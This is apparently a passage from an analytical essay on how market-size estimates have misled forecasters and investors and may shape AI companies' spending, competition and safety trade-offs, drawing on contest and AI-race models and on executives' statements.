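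Funk recommends asking how many customers already use a technology, what they think of it and whether its suppliers make money. When he applied this test to ride-hailing in 2019, he expected Uber could become more profitable only by raising fares or paying drivers less, because it used the same kinds of cars, drivers and roads as taxis. Fares rose and Uber now makes a profit, but its ride bookings have more than doubled since 2018, so the losses that worried him were a poor guide to demand.

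### Ranges and repeated estimates

A range conveys uncertainty better than a single number only if it is wide enough, and several of these ranges were too narrow. Rothschild expected the British 3G auction to raise £1–3 billion, but it raised £22.5 billion. Anthropic's actual figure was more than three times the top of its own range. In the roadshows, most companies fell short of even the low end of their targets. Forecasters could base the width of a range on past errors. Brokers' forecasts of peak drug sales missed by 40% or more in almost two-thirds of cases, so a range of 40% on either side would have contained the true figure only a little more than a third of the time.

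Estimating the same market in several ways, as *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends, also shows how uncertain the estimates are. WeWork did this in its prospectus, and its two totals differed by a factor of 1.9. The gap was a useful warning, although both totals were upper limits and neither could show what WeWork would earn.

### Disclosure rules

Damodaran worked with Dan McCarthy and Maxime Cohen on his proposed rules for companies that quote a TAM, which include a compulsory market-share forecast and continued reporting. Cooley currently advises companies to state whether their market data come from independent sources or from research they paid for. Investors can use that information to judge possible bias, but they don't learn from it how much of the market the company expects to win.

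The proposal would apply only to companies that base their case on a large market. In slides published by NYU Stern, Damodaran also wants companies that sell by the transaction to report active customers, total orders and promotional spending. Investors could then tell whether revenue was growing through more customers, more orders per customer or larger orders, and whether discounts were driving the growth. They can already do a similar check on Uber using its trips and monthly users.

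Damodaran gives the proposal little chance of adoption, so the evidence for it is indirect. American law gives established companies some protection when their forecasts prove wrong but excludes first share sales, so a compulsory market-share forecast would expose new companies to lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits is one reason companies put their targets in roadshows, which investors rarely cite in court. Of 88 class actions over disclosures by companies in the roadshow study, only two mentioned roadshow material. *Finding an Alternative Disclosure Path*, by the same researchers, notes that companies stop publishing their targets after the share sale, so the requirement to keep reporting also addresses a gap.

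The rules would make estimates easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. Damodaran's own 2014 estimate for Uber stated the existing market and Uber's expected share, and it was still far too low.

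## How market-size estimates affect AI spending and competition

A large market estimate can raise spending by attracting more companies than the market will support and by making each of them willing to spend more to win. Damodaran studied the first effect with Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at UCLA.

### The big market delusion

Cornell and Damodaran argue in *The Big Market Delusion* (2020) that big markets attract overconfident founders, who each expect to win, and overconfident investors, who each expect to have picked the winner. Suppose six start-ups enter a market that will be worth $100 billion a year, and each raises money on the expectation of a 25% share. Any one of these plans could come true, but together they add up to $150 billion. If investors believe all six plans, they will overpay by half, even when the estimate of the market's size is correct. Share prices fall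 when the companies' results show that the market is too small for all of them.

Investors often don't notice the overlap because they price young companies by user numbers or growth. Damodaran (2019) adds in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* that founders cite the market's size but rarely explain why their own company should win it.

In 1999, 295 internet companies went public, accounting for more than 60% of all initial public offerings that year. An index of a hundred internet companies rose 250% in a year and was worth $2.9 trillion at its peak in early 2000. More than two-thirds of the listed online retailers then failed, and Amazon lost 90% of its value.

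In August 2015 Damodaran calculated how much revenue each listed online advertising company would need in 2025 to justify its share price. The total was $523 billion. Advertisers had spent $138 billion online in 2014, and he estimated that they would spend $466 billion in 2025, using assumptions he considered optimistic. Investors were therefore paying for more revenue than he thought the whole market could produce.

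In October 2018, as Canada legalised cannabis, cautious forecasters expected world sales of $70 billion in 2024, and bolder ones expected nearly $150 billion. The ten largest listed producers were together worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their revenue. One of them, Tilray, was worth $13 billion on revenue of $28 million. Cannabis shares lost more than half their value within about a year, and Tilray's fell 81%.

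The advertising example looks weaker now. If SpaceX's figure of $600 billion for online advertising in 2025 is right, the market was larger than both Damodaran's ceiling and the revenue implied by the prices investors had paid. Facebook needed $129 billion of revenue in 2025 to justify its 2015 price, and its parent company, Meta, passed that in 2023. Some online advertising companies, including Twitter, did disappoint, but investors who bought the whole group were not obviously deluded. Damodaran had underestimated a growing market, as he did with Uber. Two clear cases remain, both chosen to illustrate the theory. The article, which the journal published as an opinion piece without peer review, does not count the big markets in which prices never fell.

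### Damodaran on AI

Damodaran applied the idea to AI in a June 2026 interview, published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. He expected companies to overreach, prices to correct and a few winners to emerge. He said AI was a real change, unlike the "metaverse" of virtual worlds on which Facebook had spent billions. In Top Traders Unplugged's *We're Not Asking the Right Questions on AI*, he warned that investors could be right about AI and still be wrong about every investment they based on it.

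His 2015 test can be repeated for AI, using the $5 trillion of revenue that he thinks the industry would need in 2036. According to Montgomery's *A value investor's framework for AI*, he estimates that the eventual market will be worth from under $1 trillion, if AI remains a basic tool in a few industries, to over $10 trillion, if it replaces workers around the world. The required revenue falls inside that range, so the test shows that AI companies' prices depend on AI replacing many workers, but not that the companies are overpriced.

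He is more worried about the consequences of a correction than he used to be. As Fortune (2024) reported, he and Cornell wrote that bubbles are "not necessarily a negative", because the dot-com boom left lasting changes. But dot-com companies built little and financed themselves mostly by selling shares, so shareholders bore the losses. AI companies are building data centres, partly with borrowed money, and he fears that defaults would spread the damage to the rest of society.

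### A contest for one prize

The second effect, higher spending by each company, is easiest to see in a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Several equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and the others together spend y, its expected profit is:

V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

The firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1. With n equal firms, y is (n − 1) times x, and the result is:

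spending per firm = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

If four firms compete for a $1 trillion prize, each spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. Each wins $250 billion on average, so its expected profit is $62.5 billion. Adding firms lowers each one's spending but raises the total, which approaches the full value of the prize.

Firms spend in proportion to the size of the prize they expect. The table shows what happens to four firms when the real prize is $1 trillion but they expect a different amount.

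| Prize the firms believe in | Spending per firm | Total spending | Average result per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $94 billion | $375 billion | $156 billion profit |
| $1 trillion | $187.5 billion | $750 billion | $62.5 billion profit |
| $1.33 trillion | $250 billion | $1 trillion | none |
| $2 trillion | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion | $125 billion loss |

If the estimate is only a third too high, the firms' spending uses up the entire profit. Several forecasts in the earlier cases were off by much more. Bidders for 3G licences could also overpay through the winner's curse, but here all four firms overspend even though they agree on what the prize is worth.

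The prize in the formula, V, is the profit a winner would earn before subtracting what it spent on the contest, so a $30 trillion total addressable market can't be used as V. The $750 billion in the example is, by coincidence, close to the $720–740 billion that Fitzgerald reports four technology companies plan to spend in 2026. The companies' figure covers only one year, and some of that spending serves customers who are already paying.

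The model also leaves out several features of the AI market:

- Firms differ in what they believe. If one of two firms believes the prize is $1 trillion and the other $500 billion, the first spends $222 billion and the second $111 billion. If both believed in $1 trillion, each would spend $250 billion. One firm's caution therefore lowers its rival's spending too.
- Several firms can win. If they divide the market in proportion to their spending, the formula does not change. But if half of the $1 trillion goes to firms regardless of how much they spend, they compete only for the other half and spend half as much.
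- Data centres produce something customers want, so spending can enlarge the market as well as divide it.

### What executives have said

On 23 July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, whether the industry might have too many data centres by the following year. He answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", because Alphabet could use spare equipment elsewhere in its business for years (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from $13 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

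Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument more bluntly in September 2025. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, were possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history (Fortune, 2025). Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to its American data centres and operations through 2028.

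Zuckerberg's argument can be written as a rule. Building early makes sense if:

probability that early capacity is needed > money wasted if it isn't ÷ (money wasted + profit lost by being late)

If Meta risked wasting $200 billion by building data centres early and would lose $1 trillion by being late, it should build early if the probability that it will need them early is above about 17%. If being late would cost $5 trillion, a probability of about 4% is enough. A larger market estimate therefore reduces the evidence a company needs before it spends, and a large enough estimate makes almost any data centre look worth building.

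The rule assumes that a company can survive wasting the money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in February 2026 that his company might not. If he was off by a year, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, he said, "then you go bankrupt" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). For example, a company with $10 billion of revenue that buys computing for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth has $50 billion to pay for computing it bought expecting $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue run rate then grew ninefold in ten months. It made an operating loss in the third quarter after spending $5 billion on short-term computing, which suggests that being too cautious was also expensive.

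By October 2026, AI spending had become harder to finance even for the largest companies. In the second quarter, Alphabet spent more cash than it took in for the first time in its more than 20 years as a public company. Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta had now done the same. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, still said that a company has to invest for long-term growth because "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake (2026), *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*).

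Porat was responding to Chris Wood at the investment bank Jefferies, who had predicted that the boom would destroy a lot of capital as cheaper Chinese models took market share. She called it illogical to expect poor returns when Google could not build fast enough to meet demand. She had good evidence, since Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82% in a year and its operating profit had more than tripled. But shortages show only that customers want computing at today's prices, and those prices could fall when the new data centres open.

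Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 1 September 2026 that he was worried about the world's plans but not his own company's. He pointed to new cloud companies that were promising huge data centres without the revenue or buyers to support them, according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. Cornell and Damodaran's theory predicts this attitude, in which each company thinks the industry is overbuilding but considers itself the exception.

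### Whether AI will have a single winner

The fear of underinvesting is strongest if the leader takes the whole market. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called a winner-take-all market unlikely because large investors would buy shares in all the leading companies. That reasoning is about who gets investors' money and is little evidence of which AI products customers will buy.

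Better evidence comes from the products. Pichai said in the July 2024 call that the leading models were "converging towards a sort of base capabilities". Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI both had tens of billions of dollars of annualised revenue, and Google's cloud business was growing quickly. SpaceX rents its data centres to Google and Anthropic, its competitors in AI, for almost $2 billion by Damodaran's estimate. Companies lose less by building too much or too late when they can rent computing to and from rivals.

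The economist Paul Krugman argues in *When the Chips Are Down* that the spending is justified only if AI brings large economic gains and the first companies to build it keep a large share of them. Chinese developers with cheaper and almost equally good models could prevent those companies from keeping that share. The prize in the contest model would then be much smaller than the market, and being late would do less harm than Zuckerberg assumed.

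Damodaran has praised Apple for its restraint, since it can learn from others' expensive mistakes. He thinks fear of not being first is driving the other large technology companies to overinvest. The opposing argument is that whoever leads in AI may improve faster, because AI can help develop its successors. If so, a small lead could become permanent, and evidence from today's product market would be a poor guide.

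### Which came first, the estimate or the spending

Published estimates have usually come after the spending they seem to justify. The UMTS Forum published its 3G forecast after the two most expensive licence auctions. Uber published its $5.7 trillion figure after years of losses, and SpaceX published its $28.5 trillion figure in a share offering after buying xAI. Damodaran said of SpaceX's investors that people "make decisions first" and look for reasons later. Companies may do the same, although he was not talking about them.

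A late estimate can still fund the next round of spending by raising the price at which a company sells shares. SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a value of $1.8 trillion and was soon worth about $2.7 trillion. Damodaran valued it at $1.3 trillion, assuming an AI market of $5–6 trillion instead of the $26 trillion in the prospectus. When he assumed a larger business in AI for companies, his valuation hardly changed, because he expected thin margins and heavy investment. Investors who think as he does would therefore pay little extra for a larger market. He doubts that most of SpaceX's buyers thought this way, because the argument he heard for the share price considered only the size of the market.

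This effect should be strongest for companies that depend on outside money, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet and Meta can pay for more of their spending from their existing businesses, and investors have not encouraged them to spend more. Alphabet's shares fell more than 6% the day after it raised its spending plan in July 2026. It is hard to attribute these companies' spending to excitement about market size when their own shareholders have doubts about it.

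Their executives also rarely mention a market estimate. Porat talked about customers waiting for capacity. In 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, cited the rapid growth of its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, according to Axios' *Tech's AI message to Wall Street* (2024). Zuckerberg's argument depends on when superintelligence arrives, which estimates based on users and prices don't include. Amodei said in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with "our authoritarian adversaries", creates "a lot of pressure to push things". A government or company that fears losing a strategic race would spend heavily even if it expected modest revenue.

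Executives' public statements are weak evidence of their motives, since an executive who wanted to dominate a $30 trillion market would still have reasons to talk about customers instead. Internal forecasts would be better evidence, but most are private. The public evidence suggests that current demand and the belief that AI will become much more powerful matter most to the largest buyers, while market estimates matter more when a company is raising money.

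### Models of races and safety

Companies can compete by spending more or by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety level.

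A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any winner causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. By letting the leader win, it would get s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays only if s is greater than d ÷ e, so the leader can be this careful without losing:

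leader's safety = d ÷ e (or 1, if that is lower)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and there is a 60% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

The prize is always 1, so its size in dollars does not appear in the model. It can be added by assuming that each team gets a benefit B from safe AI whoever builds it, that the winner also earns a profit V, and that a disaster destroys both. Enmity is then V ÷ (B + V). For a lead of 0.2:

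| Winner's profit compared with the shared benefit | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third as large | 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Three times as large | 0.75 | 0.27 | 73% |

In this version, a larger market estimate makes the race more dangerous if it raises what the winner gets relative to what everyone gets. If both rise in proportion, the danger stays the same. A smaller lead also increases the danger, so heavy spending by companies trying to catch up could reduce safety even if their market estimates were accurate.

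Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams racing to build AI can increase the danger of a disaster, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. AI companies give their rivals some of this information by publishing test scores with every new model.

Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020) reached a different result about the prize in *To Regulate or Not*. In their model, developers copy whichever strategy earns more. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its own gains. Two developers of the same kind split the prize on average, and a careless one beats a careful one. When the prize is much larger than the profits earned along the way, it cancels out of the comparison:

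- All developers would be better off if everyone was careful once p is above 1 − 1 ÷ s.
- Carefulness spreads only when p is above 1 − 1 ÷ (3s).

If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, careless development spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. Raising the prize from $1 trillion to $30 trillion would not move either threshold, because in this model the size of the prize stops mattering once it is much larger than ordinary profits.

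Both models assume that precautions only slow a developer down, but customers may also pay for them. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran notes that companies give AI products access to their secrets and data, so trust could become a competitive advantage. He expects trust to depend more on how AI developers behave than on the principles they publish.

### Evidence that competition has changed safety decisions

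The clearest evidence that competition can weaken safety standards is in the companies' own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its standard because of a competitor, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has ever done so.

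Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors went ahead. His reasoning is close to that of the second team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. The company still promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

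The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster, but outsiders can't tell how much of the time saved came from better methods and how much from rushing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its safety report weeks later.

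None of this evidence connects a safety decision to the size of a market. It shows companies responding to competitors, which they might also do in a small market. No one has measured how cautious a company is in a way that could be compared with its revenue forecasts, so the effect in the table above has not been tested.

Market-size estimates most likely affect AI spending and competition through share prices. In September 2026 leaders of the AI industry called for slower development, and Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) found investors uneasy about the rally in AI shares, though some thought that guardrails could ultimately benefit the industry. A company whose share price is based on the expectation of a very large market has more to lose by slowing down, especially if it needs to sell more shares to pay for its data centres.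 A company's legal form may matter too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Axios suggested that some investors might pay less for its shares for that reason.
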